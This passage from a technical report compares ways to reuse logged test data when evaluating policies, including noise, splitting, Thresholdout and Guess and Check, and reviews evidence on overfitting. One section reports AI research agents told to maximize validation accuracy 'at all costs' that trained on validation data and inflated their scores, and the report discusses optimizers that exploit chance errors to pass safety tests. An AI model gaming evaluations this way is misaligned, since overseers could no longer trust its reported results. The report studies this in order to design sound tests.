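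A conservative proposer responds less and less to new results. Gradient descent, a standard method for training models, behaves this way if its steps get smaller over time. If the response halves with each test, it falls below a spacing of 0.01 after seven tests, and later results change nothing. For these proposers, Zrnic and Hardt prove an error bound on the order of (m log k)^(1/4)/√n, where m is now the number of tests before the response disappears. The proof requires the tester to add noise to every answer, so the bound does not cover ordinary reuse.

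Zrnic and Hardt relate the two kinds of proposer to known human biases toward recent evidence and first impressions. They offer this comparison as motivation and do not measure how real analysts behave. They also warn that a short memory is not enough by itself, because a proposer who can see only the last few candidates and their results can encode older results in the details of each new candidate and read them back later.

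Ordinary policy improvement can preserve old results in much the same way, even if no one intends to hide them. A proposer that starts from the last approved policy and changes one part of it carries forward every change that passed earlier tests. Its state includes the policy itself, so the bound for progressive proposers applies only if old changes fade from the policy over time. Daedalus2 is not clearly progressive or conservative. It keeps all its training data, so an early approval can influence every later candidate. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, which makes Daedalus2 resemble a conservative proposer, but a small change in the data may still lead its search to a very different candidate.

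## Do proposers exploit the errors in the log?

Corrections, added noise and separate data protect the tester even from a proposer who does as much damage as possible. A tester needs that much protection only if real proposers find policies that score well by chance, whether on purpose or as a side effect of optimization. The main evidence on whether they do comes from machine learning, where researchers have tuned classifiers on the same test sets for years.

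### New test sets for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labeled images that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost a decade before Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took new images from the original sources, repeated the original selection and labeling procedures, and ran published models on the new images, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

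Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, while the random error in the new scores was only about 1 point. The likely explanations are that years of tuning inflated the old scores or that the new images are harder.

Recht and colleagues tested whether tuning had inflated the scores by comparing older and newer models. Newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have lost the most accuracy on new images if tuning had inflated the scores, but they lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% on the old images to 95.5% on the new ones, while a method that predates modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to 1.69 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet.

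In a second experiment, Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how many paid workers had to agree that an image showed a given object. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original images for the set with the highest agreement, but 12 points lower for the set that best matched the original level of agreement. Small differences in image selection can therefore account for the whole drop.

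This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but a smaller amount could have gone unnoticed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would not change the comparison between models. Harder images can also widen the score gaps between models, which could hide a modest loss among the newer ones. A cleaner test would need old and new images from a single random split.

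### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions provide such a split by dividing each test set at random into a public part, whose scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

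Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the score. In 29 of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points, and it was as likely to be negative as positive. They found a flaw in each of the other five. One was not split truly at random, three had a public or private part of about 200 examples or fewer, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The two scores agreed closely even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. Their results suggest that 10,000 examples is a reasonable minimum for a test set.

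Overfitting should affect the best submissions most. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest accuracy competitions, public and private accuracy differed by at most about 1 point. In one of these competitions, the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, public accuracy was around 55%, which was about 1 point too high. Some of this gap would have appeared without any adaptation, because the top 10% by public score includes submissions that were lucky on the public part of the test data.

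Roelofs and colleagues reasonably call such an effect small, since it hardly changes which submissions look good, but a safety test has a stricter standard. The public part of the Allstate data had 59,657 examples, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.5 points. An overestimate of 1 point is twice that margin, so a test with this margin would usually pass a model slightly worse than the baseline.

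Some competition participants deliberately exploit the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants. One team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score. It ranked first there and eighth in the final ranking.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, similarly finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, although both vary considerably and some competitions have large gaps between the two.

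### Why many classes make overfitting harder

ImageNet's 1,000 classes may have protected it. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer when there are only two possible labels, but rules out only one option when there are m equally plausible labels. Feldman and colleagues prove that, in the range that matters most, an attacker needs at least on the order of m times as many queries to achieve the same bias as with two labels. Their refined version of the majority vote achieves a bias proportional to √(k/n)/m.

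Feldman and colleagues also attacked the real ImageNet test set, starting from a standard model with about 75% accuracy. The model's two most likely labels for an image usually include the right one, so choosing only between those labels gives the attacker nearly a two-class problem. With 5,000 queries, the best attack raised measured accuracy by about 3 points. They doubt that well-intentioned researchers would do anything this sophisticated by accident. The result makes it unlikely that overfitting caused most of the 11-to-14-point drop on the new ImageNet images.

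A policy with many possible actions gets only part of this protection. Suppose the website in the advertising example shows each of m advertisements equally often. A policy's choice matches the recorded advertisement as often as a classifier's random guess matches one of m labels, but the importance weight multiplies every match by m. This cancels the factor 1/m in the attack's bias, so the estimate is again too high by an amount proportional to √(k/n), regardless of m. The standard deviation of the scores also grows with √m. If the tester bases its margin on the measured noise, the attack therefore needs about m times as many tests to overcome it.

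### AI research agents

The studies from 2019 mostly concern people, who test a limited number of ideas and forget many of the results. An AI research agent is a program built around a language model that writes training code, runs it, reads the score and revises the code. It can do this hundreds of times and record every score.

#### Hundreds of attempts on eight datasets

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested agents based on the language model Claude Opus on eight machine learning tasks, from census data to image generation. Each agent tried up to several hundred solutions and saw the validation score for each, but not the validation examples. Its instructions were "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." Bertran and colleagues then scored every new best solution on sealed data. On all eight tasks, the gap between the validation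 and sealed scores stayed small and did not visibly widen as the number of attempts grew.

In a second set of runs, the agents learned only whether each solution beat the best one so far, and they were limited to 50 attempts and seven improvements. They did at least as well on the sealed data as agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and sealed accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. All the gaps were within the proven 95% confidence intervals, which extended 0.6 to 2.5 points on either side.

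The largest gap, 1.9 points, is probably not due to chance alone. The smallest validation set among these five tasks had 5,000 examples, and so did its sealed set. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, scores on two random sets of that size typically differ by about 0.6 points. The rest of the gap could reflect mild overfitting or a difference between the two sets.

Bertran and colleagues think the agents overfit so little because good solutions are easy to describe. They condensed each of 41 successful solutions into at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave each description to a new agent that had the training data but no access to validation scores. In 38 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original validation score or beat it. The counting argument for pass-or-fail reports applies here too, because only a limited number of solutions can be described in so few tokens.

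The evidence is weaker than it may appear. Since 5% of a 90% accuracy is 4.5 points, a solution could have been overestimated by nearly the whole margin of the running example and still have counted as reproduced. The formal bound is also loose, as Bertran and colleagues note. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound would require about 76,700 trajectories in the running example and would cover only the new agent's solution.

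The same agents overfit badly under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". For some tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the sealed score, often because the agent had trained on the validation data. New agents with short descriptions could not reproduce these gains.

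The experiment shows that an agent will exploit test data if it has access to them and a reason to do so. A tester can prevent direct access by keeping the log hidden. But the experiment changed both the instructions and the access to data, so it doesn't show what an equally aggressive agent would do if it saw only the scores.

#### Three-day searches

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, studied longer searches by running agents developed at Meta on 30 past Kaggle competitions for 72 hours with eight graphics processors. They report that an ordinary agent with one processor tests only about 1 to 20 solutions a day on demanding tasks. At eight times that rate, a three-day search would test roughly 24 to 480 solutions.

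In one version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden tenth of the available labeled data, and used another hidden tenth only to pick the final solution. The table shows the final solution's average percentile among human competitors on the competition's test data.

| Scoring during the search | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
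|---|---|---|---|
| By the agents, on data they chose | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By a separate program, on fixed hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

When the agents scored their own solutions, they made no progress after the first day. Earlier researchers had attributed such stagnation to overfitting, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame lucky data splits and bugs in the scoring code. When the scoring was fixed and hidden from them, the agents kept improving their results even though they reused the same data for three days. It made little difference whether the program picked the final solution using those data or the untouched tenth.

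They also compared the chosen solution with the one that would have done best on the test data. The gap was about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that in an earlier study of similar agents, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), choosing by test score would have raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 points. Such gaps overstate the harm, because a solution picked for its test score also benefits from luck in the test data.

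For a safety test, the more serious limitation is that these figures measure the quality of the chosen solution, not the error in its search score. An agent can keep finding better solutions while their scores become more inflated. The results therefore show that reuse did little harm to the search, but not that a confidence bound computed from the reused data would still be valid. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing time.

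AutoResearchExam, a benchmark from the company Bespoke Labs, could help track this. It has 29 research tasks in which agents work for 24 hours to improve a validation score, while the benchmark measures their progress on a hidden test.

#### Automatic tuning of settings

Simpler programs have searched by validation score for much longer. They try many settings of one training method, such as its learning rate, and keep the ones that score best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed many such searches. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, it found that overfitting is common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings do worse than the defaults.

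In earlier work that Schneider and colleagues review, scores often dropped between validation and test data, especially in datasets of about 1,000 observations or fewer. The size of the drop did not depend on how many rounds the search had run.

### What carries over to policy tests

The evidence on classifiers is most relevant to policy tests with large logs and small importance weights, because large weights make the scores noisier. Suppose every return is 1 in the advertising example where the candidate reverses the 80–20 split. An importance-weighted score then has a variance of 2.25, compared with at most 0.25 for a classifier's right-or-wrong score. A log of 10,000 visitors is therefore only about as precise as a test set of 1,100 labeled images, which is close to the size at which the tuning programs overfit most. With ten such decisions in a row, the variance is over 131,000, and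 it would take more than 500 million trajectories to match the precision of 1,000 labeled images.

Importance weights also give the proposer a new way to exploit errors in the log. A single test example can add at most one correct answer to a classifier's score, but a single trajectory can raise a policy's estimated return far more if the policy makes a recorded high-return sequence of actions hundreds of times more likely than the behavior policy did. An optimizer that uses these estimates will tend to keep changes that have this effect, even if nobody intended it to.

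The size of the steps also matters. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents tried up to several hundred solutions per task but recorded only 41 new bests across all eight tasks, or about five each. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to distinguish from the noise. Recht and colleagues, drawing on a remark by Blum and Hardt, similarly suggest that the human research community may in effect follow the Ladder by building only on clear improvements.

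A proposer that makes many small changes and keeps each one that raises the estimate on the log behaves differently. Suppose it starts with a policy exactly at the baseline and tries a series of useless changes. Each change adds independent noise to the score, with a standard deviation one-tenth that of the policy's own score.

Half the changes are kept, and each test adds about 0.04 standard errors to the estimate on average. After 46 tests, the estimate is about 1.8 standard errors too high, which equals the margin of a t-test at the 5% level. The policy then passes about half the time, although it is no better than when the search began. If each change adds as much noise as the policy's own score, about ten tests are enough to reach this point. These numbers don't depend on the size of the log.

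The proposer in this calculation receives estimates from the tester. It could not keep changes in this way if the tester reported only passes and failures against a fixed baseline, because most small changes would not alter the result. The search in Daedalus2 gets even less information from the test data.

The greatest danger comes from an optimizer that maximizes the lower confidence bound on the test data. A bound such as the t-test's rises when the estimate rises or the measured noise falls, and both contain chance errors. The optimizer therefore favors policies whose estimates are high by chance or whose measured noise is low by chance. A developer could set this up without intending to cheat, by asking a program to find the policy most likely to pass. The low error rates of people and agents on image benchmarks are weak evidence about such a program, because few of them searched in steps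 as small as the program's.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies counts false passes for the same proposer on both reused and fresh test data. Without that comparison, errors that come from the number of tests can easily be mistaken for effects of reuse. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, for example, the uncorrected tester approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. But even with fresh data, 50 independent tests, each with an error rate of exactly 10%, would produce at least one error in 99.5% of runs, so the 75% is little evidence about the effect of reuse.

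A better experiment would use a simulated task small enough for a program to calculate every policy's true value exactly, such as a gridworld. Each proposer would run for 300 rounds under two conditions:

- With reused data, the tester draws one log and uses it for every candidate.
- With fresh data, the tester draws a new log of the same size for every candidate.

Both conditions would use the same proposer, starting policy, report format and test. In the first condition, the tester would also run each candidate on a fresh log and keep that result secret. The difference between each candidate's two results would directly show the effect of reuse, even if the proposer arrived at different policies in the two conditions.

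The tester would mainly measure the share of truly bad candidates that pass in each round. The tester would also record how far each estimate is from the true value, because the error can grow for many rounds before it causes a false pass. Because all 300 tests in a reused run share one log, the tester has to repeat the whole run with a new log each time. Suppose 400 repetitions each have a bad candidate in a given round. If 5% of these pass with fresh data and 10% with reused data, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors.

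The choice of baseline matters because false passes will be rare if most candidates are truly better than the baseline, as they may have been for Daedalus2. Some runs should start from a baseline close to the best possible policy, so that most changes make the policy worse. Other runs should start from a baseline with room for improvement, as real projects often do.

How widely the results apply would depend on the choice of proposers. These could include a program like Daedalus2, a program that keeps every small apparent gain, and an optimizer that maximizes the reported lower bound. AI agents could also take part under both neutral and aggressive instructions, always without access to the log. This would isolate the effect of instructions, which Bertran and colleagues changed together with access. The experiment should also include the majority vote as a check, because a setup that fails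 to detect the majority vote's overfitting would not detect a subtler kind.

Each proposer should receive pass-or-fail reports in some runs and full estimates in others, with both small and large importance weights. If false passes rise only for the optimizer that sees full estimates, a tester could safely reuse a log with proposers like the others in the experiment. If they also rise for ordinary search programs that receive pass-or-fail reports, reuse without correction is not justified even for proposers that are not designed to exploit the log.

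## What each approach costs at realistic data sizes

When noise is added, the amount of data required grows only with the square root of the number of tests. However, the constants are so large that adding noise performs worse than the alternatives at the data sizes most organizations have. Published bounds are explicit enough to calculate the point at which adding noise becomes the better choice.

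### Where noise overtakes separate data

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues give such a bound in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. The tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every estimate. For k tests on n trajectories with scores between 0 and 1, and a whole-sequence risk of δ, every report is within

τ = σ√(2 ln(4k/δ)) + √(m/(2nδ))

of the true value. Here m is the smallest value that (k/(nσ²) − ln(1 − λ))/λ takes for λ between 0 and 1. The term with σ covers the largest of the k noise values. The other term limits how far a candidate built from the reports can overfit the log, and it shrinks as the noise grows.

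For 100 tests in the running example, the bound by Rogers and colleagues requires about 244,000 trajectories with the best choice of σ, 0.0053. (The theorem as printed has only half of the σ term, which would give 132,000, but the paper's own result on Gaussian noise gives the full term.) Separate data for each test would take 152,000. The bound by Jung and colleagues requires 320,000, but its requirement grows more slowly as the risk limit tightens. At a whole-sequence risk of 0.5%, it requires about 410,000 trajectories, compared with about 990,000 for the bound by Rogers and colleagues.

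The table shows how many tests it takes before noise needs less data than each alternative, at 5% risk.

| Alternative | Bound by Rogers and colleagues | Bound by Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data for each test | 215 tests | 360 tests |
| Estimates rounded to two decimals | 740 tests | 1,500 tests |
| Unlimited pass-or-fail reports | 41,000 tests | 80,000 tests |

With a margin of 0.05, noise and separate data both need about 360,000 trajectories to support 215 tests. With a margin of 0.1, they both need only 90,000 for the same number of tests. Noise supports more tests than separate data in larger logs. With 500,000 trajectories and a margin of 0.1, noise supports about 5,700 tests and separate data about 1,000. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* also finds noise ahead of splitting in a comparison that starts with 500,000 records and uses the same margin.

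Better proofs could lower these numbers, but probably not by much for the worst proposers. Rogers and colleagues attacked the Gaussian method with a weighted vote on 5,000 data points. The root-mean-square error was within a factor of 2.5 of their bound, even with 50,000 queries. Converting this bound to a 95% guarantee leaves some further room for improvement. For efficient methods, the data requirement will still grow with √k. However, *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) states this limit for a fixed error of 0.1, and the dependence on the margin is less settled. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) raises the question of whether on the order of √k/τ + 1/τ² data points could be enough, instead of √k/τ². At τ = 0.05, this would reduce the requirement for long sequences by a factor of about 20,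 ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Guess and Check

Rogers and colleagues conclude that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic for ordinary use. Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets the tester use any method to guess an estimate and its margin of error, and then checks the guess on data that the method has not seen:

1. The program splits the log at random into a part for guessing and a part for checking.
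2. For each candidate, the guessing method uses its own part to produce an estimate and a margin τ.
3. The program computes the candidate's average on the checking part. It also computes a smaller margin τ_h, within which this average is reliable.
4. If the guess differs from the average by at most τ − τ_h, the program reports the guess and its margin. The true value is then within τ of the guess, because the two distances add up to at most τ.
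5. Otherwise the check has failed, and the program reports the average from the checking part instead, rounded to a multiple of γ. It makes γ as large as it can while keeping the margin τ valid. If no γ works, it stops.

When a check succeeds, the proposer learns only that the guess was good enough, as in Thresholdout. But Guess and Check also certifies a margin of error for each estimate, and it does not need a preset limit on the number of failures.

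The margin τ_h depends on how many exchanges were possible. Suppose f checks have failed before test number i. The failures could have occurred at any of C(i − 1, f) combinations of positions, where C counts the ways to choose f tests from i − 1, and each could have produced about 1/γ different reports. The program therefore gives test i an error allowance of

δᵢ = δ × cᵢ₋₁ × c_f / [C(i − 1, f) × (1/γ₁) × … × (1/γ_f)],

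where c_j = 6/(π²(j + 1)²). These factors add up to 1 over all j, so the total risk stays within δ however long the testing lasts. Hoeffding's inequality then gives τ_h = √(ln(2/δᵢ)/(2n_h)), where n_h is the number of trajectories in the checking part.

In the running example, suppose the tester wants a certified margin of 0.05 and allows a guess to differ from the checking average by 0.025. If no check fails, about 11,100 checking trajectories are enough for 100 tests. If five checks fail, about 43,200 are enough. The guesses also require data, but they can often come from the proposer's search data.

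Rogers and colleagues also derive a narrower τ_h for averages close to 0 or 1, which vary less from sample to sample. They calculate how likely the observed checking average would be if the true value were at the edge of the guessed interval. In a simulation where every true value was 0.9, the narrower τ_h let the program answer almost 100 times as many queries at some data sizes. It would help with policies whose returns are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1.

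The main Guess and Check experiment used up to 40,000 queries. Most were random, but at every perfect square (the 4th, 9th, 16th query and so on) the simulated analyst combined earlier answers into a query designed to overfit. With noisy averages as guesses, Guess and Check answered more queries than either splitting or rounding once the data set had at least 2,000 points. It answered roughly 100 times as many queries as allowed by the best worst-case bound for noise. With Thresholdout as the guessing method and at least 8,000 points, it answered close to 100 times as many again.

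These gains depend on a proposer who overfits only occasionally, and Rogers and colleagues tuned every method's settings for this particular sequence of queries. The certified margins can also become too wide for a safety test. In one run with 30,000 data points, the program started with a margin of 0.06 and multiplied it by 1.4 after each failed check, up to a maximum of 0.17. The margin reached that maximum after only four of the 40,000 checks failed.

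### Rounds matter more than tests

The size of the correction also depends on how often the proposer adapts to earlier results, which Liu and colleagues measure in rounds. Splitting the data worked best in their two-round experiment, described earlier. In another experiment, each of 400 queries depended on the results before it, and adding Gaussian noise reduced the error instead.

In another comparison, they keep the number of queries almost constant and change only the number of rounds. The table shows the measured root-mean-square error.

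| Program | Raw averages | Separate data | Gaussian noise | Thresholdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 queries in 2 rounds | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 queries in 1,000 rounds | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.064 |

The number of rounds has a large effect on how much data is needed because only candidates in the same round can share test data. Testing over r rounds therefore takes r × ln(k/δ)/(2τ²) trajectories. In the running example with 100 tests, each additional round requires 1,521 trajectories, while doubling the number of tests adds only 139 per round. A proposer who submits 10,000 candidates in ten rounds needs about 24,400 trajectories, and one who submits 100 candidates in 100 rounds needs about six times as many. With nine rounds or fewer, running 100 tests with separate data for each round also takes fewer trajectories than providing unlimited pass-or-fail reports, and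 the proposer can see every result in full at the end of each round.

This approach requires the tester to know the number of rounds before dividing the data. Liu and colleagues' software, AdaptFun, estimates that number from a program's code. It builds a graph of the variables that may influence one another, calculates how often the program can visit each one, and searches for the longest chain of dependent queries. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is never too low. It can be too high, for instance when a loop alternates between two branches and AdaptFun counts both as running every time.

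AdaptFun's estimate of the number of rounds was close to the true number for most of 25 example programs. It took little more than a second to find that one 502-line program made its 326 queries in only 12 rounds. A tester who knew this would need about 21,000 trajectories in the running example instead of 573,000. Three programs with complicated nested loops took too long to analyze, and Liu and colleagues built a faster but less precise version for such cases.

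They also suggest a rule for choosing a method. The tester compares √k with r√(log k) and picks splitting if √k is much larger, noise if it is much smaller, and Thresholdout if the two are close. They tried this rule on 17 programs. With the programs' size settings at 1,000, noise had the smallest error, or tied for it, in 13 of them. With the settings at 10, Thresholdout was best in ten, and in one program the error was eight times larger with noise than with raw averages.

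Liu and colleagues point out that the rule ignores constants. For 100 tests in 100 rounds, following it means using noise, even though the guarantee for noise requires 60% more data than separate test sets do. The measured errors are consistent with this because they come from particular programs, while the guarantee has to cover every proposer.

### Prohibitive test sets and the gains from SNPL

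Feng and colleagues write that methods based on differential privacy need either very large amounts of noise or test sets that are "prohibitively large for many application domains." They say nearly the same about earlier corrections for rounded results. By contrast, Cho and colleagues report that SNPL, which also relies on differential privacy, improved detection rates by up to 300% over standard methods.

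Feng and colleagues' statement is accurate for the data sizes they study. In one of their simulations, a developer tests up to 15 models on 800 observations at a total risk of 10%. For averages of scores between 0 and 1, the bound by Rogers and colleagues would give noisy reports a margin of 0.44, while pass-or-fail reports with the full correction would have a margin of 0.09.

SNPL avoids this penalty because it solves an easier problem. It uses noise only to choose a short list for one final decision, and never has to report an accurate noisy estimate. Feng and colleagues need a guarantee that covers a long series of decisions in which the developer reacts to each result. SNPL's gains are therefore weak evidence about the penalty for giving noisy answers to an unrestricted proposer.

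### The cost of 100 tests

The table compares the approaches for 100 tests in the running example, with scores between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% risk across the whole sequence. All the approaches require independent trajectories and an environment that stays the same. The counts include only test data.

| Approach | Trajectories | What the proposer learns | Additional assumption | What ends the guarantee |
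|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data for each test | 152,000 | Everything, including the used test data | None | The unused data run out |
| Separate data for each of four rounds | 6,084 | Everything, after each round | No results leak during a round | A fifth round |
| Pass or fail, no limit on passes | 14,463 | One bit per test | The proposer learns nothing else about the log | The 100th test |
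| Pass or fail, stopping at the third pass | 3,004 | One bit per test | The same | The third pass or the 100th test |
| The Ladder, with steps of 0.05 | 11,259 | A rounded score for each new best policy | One record for everyone who shares results | The 100th test |
| Estimates rounded to two decimals | 92,000 | A rounded estimate for every candidate | The proposer learns nothing else about the log | The 100th test |
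| Noise on every estimate | 244,000 | An estimate with noise of about 0.005 | The same | The 100th test |
| Guess and Check, no failed checks | 11,100 | A certified estimate for every candidate | The guesses are good | Failed checks use up the allowance |
| A declared set of a million policies | 3,363 | Everything, including the raw log | Every candidate belongs to the set | A candidate from outside the set |
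| Reuse without correction | 600 | Whatever the tester reports | The proposer does not exploit errors in the log | No whole-sequence guarantee exists |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because its 600 trajectories are what a single test needs at 5% risk. Among the other approaches, those that need the least data either restrict the candidates or stop after a few passes. Adding noise needs the most data at this scale.

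### Five tests and 10,000 tests

| Approach | 5 tests | 100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared set of a million policies | 3,363 | 3,363 | 3,363 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the third pass | 1,243 | 3,004 | 5,767 |
| Separate data for each of four rounds | 3,688 | 6,084 | 9,768 |
| Guess and Check, no failed checks | 6,300 | 11,100 | 18,500 |
| The Ladder, with steps of 0.05 | 2,489 | 11,259 | 30,200 |
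| Pass or fail, no limit on passes | 1,286 | 14,463 | 1.4 million |
| Noise on every estimate | 58,000 | 244,000 | 2.7 million |
| Estimates rounded to two decimals | 4,294 | 92,000 | 9.2 million |
| Separate data for each test | 4,610 | 152,000 | 24.4 million |

With five tests, using separate data for each requires less than four times as many trajectories as pass-or-fail reports, and the proposer can see everything. A tester who can collect 4,610 trajectories has little reason to choose anything more complicated. Adding noise would require more than 12 times as many.

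With 10,000 tests, using separate data for each test becomes the approach that needs the most data. Adding noise now needs about a ninth as much, and less than a third as much as rounding estimates. If every candidate must receive an estimate and the tester knows nothing about the proposer, adding noise needs the least data of any approach in the table. But it still needs 2.7 million trajectories, while a tester who can limit the number of passes or rounds needs fewer than 10,000 trajectories.

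### Scores with a wide range

If scores range from 0 to b, every count in these tables grows by a factor of b², and the order stays the same. Most approaches can do better, however, by using the measured variance of the scores instead of only their range. For SNPL, Cho and colleagues use a bound of this kind, whose margin for N policies is

s√(2 ln(3N/(2δ))/n) + 3b ln(3N/(2δ))/n,

where s is the measured standard deviation. The range b appears only in the second term, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Noise cannot benefit in the same way, because it has to scale with the largest possible score.

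The difference matters for policies that make many decisions in a row. In the advertising example with ten decisions, a candidate that raises the probability of showing B from 0.2 to 0.3 has a largest weight of 58, but if every return is 1, the standard deviation of its scores is only 0.91. The table gives the trajectories needed for 100 tests of candidates like this one.

| Approach | Using only the range | Using the measured variance |
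|---|---|---|
| A declared set of a million policies | 11 million | 92,000 |
| Pass or fail, no limit on passes | 48 million | 390,000 |
| Separate data for each test | 506 million | 4.3 million |
| Noise on every estimate | 810 million | No improvement |

Adding noise now requires about 190 times as much data as using separate data, compared with 1.6 times for scores between 0 and 1. Capping the scores at 5 would reduce the amount needed with noise to about 6 million data points, but the other approaches can cap their scores too.

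### A benchmark with known policy values

These counts compare guarantees, but a tester also needs to know which approach leads to the best deployed policy. A detailed report may require more data but help the proposer find a better candidate. We can't determine which approach is best from the published experiments, because they use different tasks, proposers and measures of success. For example, Liu and colleagues measure average error, while Feng and colleagues count approvals.

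A shared benchmark could settle the question if it provided logs for policies whose true values are known. Some logs could come from small simulated tasks, as in the experiment on reuse proposed earlier. For more realistic data, the organizers could treat a large randomized experiment, such as one with a million website visitors, as the whole population. They would calculate every policy's value on all the data, then randomly sample smaller logs from it.

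Every approach would receive logs of the same size, the same proposers and the same 5% limit on the whole-sequence risk. The proposers could be those from the experiment on reuse. The log sizes should range from about 600 trajectories to several hundred thousand, to include the size at which adding noise starts to outperform using separate data. The organizers would vary the number of tests, the number of rounds and the range of the importance weights separately.

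The main result would be the true value of the last approved policy, which reflects both the loss from the correction and the usefulness of the reports. The organizers would also count the sequences with at least one false pass. With 2,000 repetitions, they could measure a 5% rate to within about one percentage point. Methods with adjustable settings, such as Guess and Check and Thresholdout, should use settings chosen on other tasks, because tuning them on the benchmark would also be adaptive reuse.
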